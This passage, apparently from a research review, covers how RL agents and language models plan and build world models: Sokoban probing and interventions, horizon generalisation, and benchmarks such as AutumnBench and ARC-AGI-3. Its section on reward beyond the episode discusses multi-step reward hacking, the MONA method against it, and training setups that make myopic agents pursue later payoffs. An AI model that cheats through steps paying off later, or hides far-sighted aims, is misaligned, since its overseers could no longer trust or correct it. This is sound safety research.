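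Ni and colleagues connect delay and stored values in the same way. Their credit assignment length measures how many one-step updates, applied backwards along a journey, an agent needs before it prefers the best action. A longer delay requires more updates, and often more experience, but the method stays the same. If the agent stores the journey and updates its values from the end backwards, a single journey may be enough.

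Hidden information makes this harder, but the principle is the same. In the active T-maze, the junction looks the same whichever cue the agent saw, so the agent needs separate values for "at the junction after seeing left" and "at the junction after seeing right". A recurrent network or transformer can use memory to tell these cases apart. Once it does, the higher value of an informed choice can spread back to the step that led to the cue.

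Long delays in training therefore make learning harder but give the agent no particular reason to plan. Evidence of planning has to come from other sources, such as a shut-door test or the plans that researchers have decoded from foraging agents.

### Longer journeys than those in training

Another apparent way to test look-ahead is to train an agent on short journeys and then give it longer ones. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study when success on nearby goals carries over to distant ones, which they call horizon generalisation.

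Their explanation depends on waypoints. Suppose the best route from the south room to the lamp passes through the west room. A policy is invariant to planning if it makes the same move whether its goal is the lamp or the waypoint in the west room. If it also makes the best move towards every goal within 5 steps, from every starting point, then it can make the best first move towards a goal nearly 10 steps away, because a waypoint on the route is within 5 steps. The same argument extends its range to 20 steps, then 40, and so on.

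Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that choose actions by a learned distance d obeying the triangle inequality:

d(start, goal) ≤ d(start, waypoint) + d(waypoint, goal)

The theorem requires the agent to be optimal on short journeys everywhere. It covers journeys between new pairs of familiar places, but not journeys involving places the agent has never visited.

In practice, errors accumulate. On a simple navigation task, a method with the triangle inequality built into its network kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance to the goal doubled. Some methods without this constraint kept about 50%. After three doublings, the first method would keep about 51% of its original success rate and the others about 13%. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some of its ability carried over,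 but no method generalised perfectly.

One suggested test is to measure how much a policy improves when a planner gives it waypoints instead of the final goal. A large improvement means that the agent can make short journeys but can't combine them into longer ones. If there is no improvement, the policy may already choose as well as it would with the planner's help, or it may ignore its goal altogether. For example, a policy that moves at random shows no improvement, even though it rarely reaches the goal.

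None of this shows that the agent plans. Myers and colleagues point out that ordinary Q-learning has this property once its values have fully converged, at least with a table and unlimited data, because it joins short journeys together as it spreads values back from the goal. Success on longer journeys can show that an agent has combined what it learned on shorter ones, but it may have done so during training.

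Failure on longer journeys is ambiguous too. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) found that success fell for every method once maze goals lay beyond a certain distance, although training the network to predict its own future representations slowed the fall. In *Tape* (2026), agents trained on puzzles with 32 steps did slightly worse on puzzles with 64. *Tape* describes agents with world models as the most affected, but its figures do not support this. On familiar rules, DreamerV3's success rate fell from 6.2% to 5.9%, about the same relative drop as for the model-free agents, and on new rules its relative drop was the smallest. All the success rates were below 9%, so the agents had little ability to carry over to longer puzzles.

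In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a language-model agent trained on 4-step workflows completed 5 of 20 tasks with 8 steps and none of 20 with 16. Agents trained at the longer lengths completed nearly all of them, so the tasks could be learned. However, the 16-step result adds little to the 8-step result. If an agent has a constant chance of failing at each step and completes a quarter of 8-step tasks, it should complete only a sixteenth of 16-step tasks, or about one of the 20.

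*CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on tasks that needed up to 14 calls to software tools and tested them on tasks that needed 16–18 or 24–28. As training moved on to harder tasks, the two larger models improved on both sets, while the smallest eventually got worse on the longer tasks. The score was the share of checks an agent passed, so it can rise even if the agent completes no more tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that agents' performance collapsed on long enough tasks in all four domains it tested. Also measuring how often the agent fails at each step can help designers find out why, since even a low failure rate compounds over a long task.

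### Reward beyond the episode

Some safety researchers want agents that do not look far ahead. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent only on the immediate reward for each action, so that it does not learn to cheat through a series of steps that pay off later. The reward includes an overseer's approval of actions that seem useful for the future, so the agent may take far-sighted actions even though the overseer supplied the foresight.

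Such methods depend on the agent ignoring later rewards. One experiment that Hubinger proposed in 2019 uses an environment in which an agent can take an action that raises its reward only in the next episode. The experimenter measures how often the agent does this, then repeats the test with population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best.

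Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, ran a small test of this kind. They set the discount factor to 0, so that each step is in effect its own episode, and had an agent play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. It receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
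| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more now than cooperating, whatever the agent did before. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that cares only about the present reward should defect. It also doesn't need a model, by the theorem on immediate goals.

Agents defected as intended under a standard learning method, but they often learned to cooperate under population-based training, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Agents that happened to cooperate had better scores when the program compared them, so it copied them more often. Only the training method changed between the two cases, not the reward or the discount factor.

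These agents could not have been looking ahead, because they observed nothing and their policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. Selection between agents favoured choices with later benefits, which made the agents appear to care about the future.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when the program compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now collecting the benefit. The same correlation can mislead an agent that trains alone. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last choice, its estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting came mostly from steps that followed defection. This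 made cooperating look better for the present step than it was.

The researchers' remedy moves the agents between copies of the environment, so that a different agent gets the benefit of each cooperative choice. This reduced cooperation to nearly the intended level in most settings, but it could still reach 20% with 10 agents and replacement after every step. The remedy did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training improved the recommender's predictions faster but also changed users' interests more.

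A recommender can become far-sighted without a population of agents. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a system that chooses each video to maximize the user's total watch time in that session. The system treats this total as the immediate score for one recommendation, so each choice is short-sighted in form, but the total also depends on the videos it recommends later. If the company repeatedly deploys the system, collects new data and retrains it, each round improves on the choices of the last. The paper proves that in a simple version of this process, the system eventually reaches the best long-term policy. A test for short-sightedness therefore has to include the whole training process, with any retraining and selection between agents, because a single round may show nothing wrong.

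## Looking inside agents for plans

Neither far-sighted behaviour nor a world model recovered from an agent's choices shows that the agent plans. Some researchers have therefore looked for plans inside trained networks, mostly in one family of networks playing one puzzle game.

### Why researchers use Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull. A box in a corner can't be moved out, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The usual research version has an 8 × 8 floor, four boxes, four targets and a limit of about 120 moves.

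The rewards can lead an agent into such mistakes. It earns 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and it loses a little with every move. Suppose the nearest target is at the entrance to a corridor that leads to another box. Pushing a box onto that target earns 1 immediately but blocks the corridor. Bush and colleagues trained their agent with a discount factor of 0.97, which makes finishing the level 30 moves later worth 10 × 0.97³⁰ = 4.0. The agent therefore does better by leaving the target empty for now, but to choose this it has to recognize that the push would prevent it from finishing the level.

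A program generates hundreds of thousands of levels, too many for an agent to memorise a solution to each. But an agent could still learn to recognise traps by their appearance instead of planning.

### A network that does better when it waits

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a model-free method. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square, and each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and runs all of them three times before every move; each run is called a tick. No part of the network is built to predict the next board, and its structure, unlike that of some earlier networks, does not imitate a planning algorithm.

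After a billion training steps, the agent with grid-shaped memory solved 99% of new levels. A large feedforward network solved 96%, an agent with a built-in model 84%, and a recurrent network without grid-shaped memory 74%.

The researchers then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running. With this pause, the agent solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, although nothing on the board had changed. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

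We would expect this from an agent working out a solution, since a table of stored responses gains nothing from a delay. But the test does not show what the network does during the delay. The network begins each level with an empty memory and might just need a few steps to finish recognising the board.

### Reading the agent's intentions

Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design that solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it might store a plan as a map of what will happen on each square. They trained one set of probes to read the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and another to read the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Both sets can also output "never".

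As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board instead of the network's activity. If that probe had done equally well, the answer could have come from the layout of nearby walls and boxes. They scored the probes with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed and false predictions. When the probes could read a 3 × 3 patch of squares, those trained on the network scored 0.92–0.94 for the four directions of box pushes, and those trained on the picture scored 0.40–0.42. For the agent's own steps, the scores were 0.85–0.87 and 0.33–0.35, respectively.

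The researchers also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves: one for the next step, one for the step after that, and so on. Probes for this list did only slightly better than the control, even though they could read a whole layer at once. The network therefore seems to store routes on the board rather than a list of moves.

When the agent stood still for five steps, its network ran for 15 extra ticks, during which the routes read by the probes became better predictions of what the agent later did. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that would have trapped the agent, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

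Bush and colleagues also built levels with the corridor trap described above and varied the corridor's length. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two steps of waiting when it was 10, and three when it was 14. This is stronger evidence of planning than a general improvement with extra time, because recognising the board should not take longer when the corridor is longer. The probes showed a route growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the agent no longer planned to make the tempting push.

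### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues also altered these routes to check whether the agent uses them. They used levels where a short path and a long path lead to the same result and the agent normally takes the short one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long path. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

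Any disturbance might push an agent off its usual path, so the researchers repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar strength. They tested each type of intervention on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
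| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

A success rate of 56.2% is less impressive given that random patterns, the control, achieved 31.5%. Success rates also varied widely among the random patterns, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. The strength of an intervention needs checking too, because a weak one changes nothing and a very strong one pushes the network into states it never reaches in normal play.

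Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. The researchers added an arrow to the network's activity, marking a step by the agent into the corridor. When they added it at the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The arrow did not specify where to push the box, so the network must have computed that a box on the entrance would conflict with the step.

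### Pacing to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and noticed that it sometimes walked in a small circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward, but the researchers suspected that circling gave the agent time to improve its plan before making a push it could not undo.

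They found 13,702 of these circles in medium-difficulty levels, most starting within the first five moves. On hard levels, the plans decoded with probes at the start of a circle had an average F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.68 at the same point in episodes without one. The plans then improved faster during the circles, by 0.0096 per step compared with 0.0060. This comparison is not conclusive, because it matches steps by time, not by level, and the agent may circle more often in levels where its plans start badly.

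Two interventions gave better evidence. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they instead made it stand still for the same number of steps just as it was about to circle, it then followed its original path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. The agent evidently did not need to circle as long as the network had the time.

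The researchers also retrained the network with an option to do nothing, which was penalized less than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still instead of circling, while the total time it spent on both stayed roughly constant. Some of the circling may still be accidental.

The extra time mainly prevents hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only when it waited six steps first, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without the wait.

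### Information the agent barely uses

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the plan-changing test on standard hard levels instead of specially made ones. At each step they altered the direction stored at one square and checked whether the agent's action changed to match. Altering the box direction worked 49.3% of the time on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the alternative directions worked, leaving out pushes that would obviously trap the box.

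Altering the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the more generous count, even though the probe for it had an F1 of 0.72. So a probe can read the agent's path fairly well even when that information has little effect on what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues had success rates above 90% when they changed the agent's path, which seems to contradict this. But in their levels the agent had a long walk to the boxes, and they altered many squares at every step. In ordinary levels the agent is often pushing a box, and the plan for the box then determines the agent's move. An intervention that works in levels designed for it may therefore make a representation seem more important than it is in general.

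### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to examine the network's individual connections. The network keeps 96 numbers for each square across its three layers. Each of these numbers, taken over all the squares, forms a grid that the researchers call a channel. They found that 59 of the 96 channels store routes. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

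Suppose a box is on square 1 of an empty row and the target is on square 7, so the agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 6. In simplified form, the network does the following:

1. It detects the box and the target in the picture, and marks "right" on squares 1 and 6.
2. Its connections copy each mark to the next square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Squares 2 and 5 are marked next, then 3 and 4, and the two halves meet.
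3. If a wall is in the way, the network puts a negative value there. The same connections carry the negative value back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two routes use the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one wins.

Other connections let a route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate channels in the network store the second direction until the first box has passed.

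Although nobody designed the network to have a world model, the connections that extend a route contain part of one, since they encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it.

The researchers tested their labels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, and performance still fell by 41.3%. Changing the route channels directly also controlled the agent better than using probes had. It worked 86.3% of the time for boxes, compared with 82.5% for the probes, and 53.2% of the time for the agent's own path, compared with 20.7%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also relied on channels that merely vary along with the plan.

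Whether all this amounts to planning depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. In their 2024 study, the researchers looked for a value attached to each competing plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans and pick the best. The later study shows that the network discards routes that cannot work and chooses between those that can. This fits Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, which requires an agent to predict the consequences of its plans in some way, but not a stricter one that requires it to calculate the reward each plan would bring.

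The network's criteria for choosing a route also differ slightly from its reward. Every move reduces the reward, but the strength of a route does not reflect its length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Giving the same question to AI researchers

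In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung used the Sokoban work to test whether AI systems can do research without a clear measure of progress. They gave a group of AI agents the game, a trained network and the question of whether the network forms internal plans. The agents worked in an environment called Station, without internet access or the results that Bush and colleagues had published. Du and Chung divided those results into 11 findings and counted how many the agents' reports stated and supported with evidence.

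Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 findings, or 75.8%. Two other automated research systems, given equal experiment time, recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station did best at finding probes that worked, and less well at describing how plans develop and at changing those plans. It did not discover that the network plans from both ends.

The language models behind these agents may have seen the 2025 paper in training. But the other systems used some of the same models and recovered little, so remembering the paper was probably not enough. Du and Chung found that early on, the weaker systems had often chosen unsuitable things to probe for, which spoiled their later experiments. Human researchers face the same risk. If Bush and colleagues had tested only for a numbered list of moves, they might have concluded that the network had no plan.

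### Foraging without a full view

Unlike Sokoban agents, which see the whole board, the agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) see only their immediate surroundings. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid where an agent has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new world.

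The researchers trained a standard recurrent network with a model-free method, except that the network also had to keep track of its position relative to its starting point.

They then analysed the agent's movements much as biologists analyse those of animals. At first the agent made loops in different directions, returning to the start after each one, although the reward did not specifically encourage exploration. Once it had seen most of the world, it mainly walked straight between food patches it knew. A statistical model of its return visits showed that it preferred patches it had visited recently and those where it had found more food. The agent therefore remembered more than the locations of patches. Agents without memory did not survive for long.

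The evidence for planning is that the researchers could use the network's activity to accurately predict the agent's position at least 50–100 steps later. They argue that behaviour alone could hardly show whether the agent was planning.

Being able to predict an agent's future position from its network does not show that the agent plans. An agent with regular habits is predictable, and if the network represents the agent's position, direction and the patch it is heading for, that may be enough to predict where it will be, even if it has never worked out a route. Training the network to track the agent's position makes some of this information easier to find. As a control, researchers could try to predict the future position from the agent's recent path and surroundings alone. They could also change the stored destination and see whether the agent goes somewhere else, as in the Sokoban experiments.

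### Do the plans survive altered puzzles?

The Sokoban networks perform well with more boxes. Guez and colleagues found that a network trained with four boxes lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven, while a smaller version lost 18.5%. Bush and colleagues found that their network formed sensible routes for five or six boxes, and did so even on boards with the agent removed.

They also added and removed walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network planned another in all five examples they show. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching.

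The new wall resembles the shut door in the lamp maze but is an easier test, because the agent can see the wall, whereas it has to remember the door. The agent also trained on boards with walls in many arrangements, so it could treat the altered board as just another level. None of these alterations changed the rules of the game. If boxes slid two squares when pushed, for example, the agent might well keep planning by the old rules, because the network connections that encode where a push leads do not change during play.

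The network also did worse on larger boards. The original version accepts only boards of one size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final part with probes that read the next move from the grid-shaped memory. Without retraining, it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training levels in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. On simple zigzag paths, it succeeded on boards up to 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 upwards, however long it waited. In the later study, the researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The network then solved a 40 × 40 level, so long routes had apparently been fading before they were complete.

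### What made planning emerge?

Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their network saved during the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. The copies whose plans were easier to read gained more from extra time. This fits the idea that the plans produce the gain, but the plans could also have become easier to read, and the gain larger, because the agent was getting better at the game.

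The network's design probably helped it form plans. Its memory matches the board square by square, and a push affects only neighbouring squares, so the network can build a route by passing marks between neighbours. Bush and colleagues found similar plans in networks with other numbers of layers and ticks, including one with nine layers and one tick per move. They also found preliminary evidence of plans in a feedforward network, where the plans improved from layer to layer instead of over time. But all of these networks process the board as a grid.

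In a simplified version of PacMan, the researchers found little with the probes that had worked in Sokoban. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, but the researchers were unsure what the network was representing and did not report interventions. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

The training levels may matter as much as the network. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, and a smaller version's was 33.5 points lower. With only 1,000, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on, perhaps because a varied set includes easy levels that prepare an agent for harder ones.

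These comparisons measured only how many levels the networks solved. The studies that found plans examined networks trained on the full 900,000 levels, so they cannot show whether a network needs that much variety to learn to plan. Researchers could test this by applying the same probes and interventions to networks trained on the smaller sets. They could also train a network on a version of the game in which the agent can pull boxes as well as push them. If plans still appeared, the danger of an irreversible mistake would not be what makes a network learn to plan.

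## Unfamiliar games as tests of current AI models

A researcher who trains a network on Sokoban knows which levels it has seen and can keep one kind of variation out of training to use in the test. Outsiders can't do this with a large company's latest language model, because its training data are vast, largely unknown, and probably include rules, code and walkthroughs for thousands of games. If such a model solves a familiar kind of maze, it may be recalling a solution to a similar one.

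Testers therefore invent new games, keep most of them secret, and let the model explore each one for the first time during the test. The model's weights usually stay fixed while it plays, so it can learn the rules only from its record of what has happened so far. The agents in the LoCA experiments practised in an environment until their behaviour settled, whereas an agent in these new games has to decide what to try and build a model of the game from a short period of play.

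### Exploring first and answering later

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-phase test called WorldTest. In the first phase, the agent explores without any reward, much like the rats in the latent-learning experiments. It can reset the world to its starting state at any time and decides when to move on. In the second phase, it gets a task with a stated goal in a world derived from the first. It knows the type of task in advance but not the details. Only the agent's actions in the second phase are scored, so the same test works for people and for any kind of program.

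AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds in which coloured objects follow hidden rules. Some resemble plant growth or building sandcastles, and others resemble board games. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- To fill in hidden parts, the agent watches a recording in which part of the grid is covered, then chooses from six options what lies under the cover at the end.
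- To detect a change, the agent plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, then identifies the step at which this happened. Late answers earn partial credit.
- To plan, the agent has to produce a given pattern in part of the grid, without resetting.

The first task tests prediction directly. The planning task sets a new goal in an unchanged world, as the latent-goal mazes did. The change-detection task requires the agent to compare what it sees with what the old rules predict, but not to act on the new rule. The shut door in the lamp maze forces an agent to find another way to its goal after a change, and none of these tasks requires that.

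### How people and models scored

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each task. They gave five AI models one attempt each, and later added Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Hidden parts | Change of rules | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
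| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |

The human score of 90.2% was based on the 80th percentile of the 20 attempts at each task, which the researchers used to allow for people who made little effort. It therefore does not describe a typical participant. On a task marked right or wrong, this method gives people full marks if about five of the 20 attempts succeed. Twenty people guessing at random among six options would achieve that about a quarter of the time. The gap between people and models was so large that it was probably real, but this method exaggerates it.

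A random guess at the hidden part is right 16.7% of the time, only slightly less often than Qwen3 was. On the planning tasks, an agent acting at random for up to 1,000 steps reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average, more often than any of the first five models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models may have stopped much sooner. But the random agent always succeeded in nine of the worlds, so reaching the goal in those worlds isn't evidence of planning.

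The researchers also tested a program that had the true rules of every world. It still did worse than people on all three types of task. It could plan only ten steps ahead, and it searched for changed rules by acting at random. An agent can therefore have a perfect model and still score badly because it uses the model poorly.

### Mistakes in exploring

People reset every world at least once, while Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a reset, which helps isolate the effect of a single difference. On a scale where 1 means the actions before and after a reset match completely, people averaged 0.64 and the five models averaged between 0.19 and 0.36.

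The models also triggered fewer of the rules as they explored, averaging 69% to 83% per world compared with 92.5% for people. Four of the five models scored reliably better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from one world show how this can happen. A blue cell there moves by itself, but Claude pressed arrow keys, watched the cell move, and concluded that the keys steered it in reverse. Claude checked once whether anything moved by itself, but it used a command for stepping through recordings instead of the action for waiting, saw no change, and concluded that nothing did. It did not discover that the cell could move by itself until the test, when it was too late to experiment.

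Warrier and colleagues also found that the models often kept making predictions from a rule they had inferred, even when they recognised that the test contradicted it.

These findings do not prove that better exploration would have raised the scores. A tester could test this by giving a model the record of a person's exploration and asking it the same questions. If the model still failed, poor exploration could not be the whole explanation.

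### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games in which the agent has to work out the goal for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation built the games and describes them in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can use some combination of five keys, an undo action and clicks on the grid. At launch, a model was told only that it was playing a game and should win, so it also had to work out what the controls did.

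The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". They rely on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers tested random play for up to a million steps to check that it could not beat any level after the first.

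The Foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps another 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, which involves sending the games to the companies' servers. It keeps a further 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and most of their mechanics are different.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve every game therefore doesn't mean that most people can.

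### Counting actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person needs. For each level, let h be the median count among the people who completed it and a the agent's count. The score for the level is

(h/a)²

In the Foundation's example, a person needs 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, so the system scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the human count. Official tests also stop a model at five times the human count to save money, so they would cut off the system in the example after 50 actions and it would score zero.

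Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last and add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human action count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/15 = 10%. An agent that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it is.

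The total is therefore not the percentage of games won. An agent could score 63% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than a person, or by completing fewer levels more efficiently.

The score counts only actions in the game, so a model loses no points for reasoning at length between moves. This scoring favours an agent that predicts the result of an action over one that has to try it to find out.

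### From below 1% to 100%

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it remembers between moves. The Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features from the model's developer.

The table shows the leading scores on the semi-private games during 2026. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores by date but does not specify the harness. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and both September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

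| Month | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
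| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The harness for the last result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Some smaller models still score very low. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, although it scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples. These games evidently require more than inferring a rule from examples that someone else has chosen.

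Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3 at launch, 0.5%, and the highest score in the AutumnBench table. Later models score so much higher on ARC-AGI-3 that we can probably infer little from the AutumnBench results about the strongest models of late 2026.

### What the harness contributes

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of the harness. The two settings preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. In one public game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings on.

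The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall with these settings, compared with an official score of 7.8%. The increase is nearly fivefold, but OpenAI says in its title that the scores tripled, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

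| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When the harness preserved earlier reasoning, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Much of the shortfall on the Standard harness must therefore come from losing information between moves, not from an inability to understand the games. The Standard harness tests note-taking as well as model-building. Oddly, Astra did better on it with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because, without a separate reasoning stage, it wrote more of its working into the notes that the harness kept.

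A harness designed for particular games can add knowledge of them, which a general-purpose memory does not. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation has also released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying people's moves. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

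The competition allows more specialised systems, but they must run without outside help. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an openly available model and reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. This entry uses short series of actions to test its ideas about a game, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Its network does not train on the test games, so whatever the system learns about a game is in those files or in its current context.

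### Search, prior knowledge or a model?

An agent can score above zero by searching. Before the launch, the Foundation ran a trial competition with three hidden games. The winner scored 12.58% using a network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71% using a map it built of the screens it had seen and how they were connected. Both explored as many possibilities as they could to try to find a winning combination.

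GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to explain by blind trial and error in the game, which would take far more actions than the model used. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

A separate test, in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, also gives direct evidence that it built world models. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened in the game. These programs amount to an explicit world model and a planner that uses it, and a researcher can read them. People in the human trials had no such tools, so the result describes Astra and its tools together.

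Finishing a level is only limited evidence that an AI model understands a game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions under the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, and Opus 4.7 never recovered from the mistake. Levels that build on each other can expose a misunderstanding that an earlier level did not reveal.

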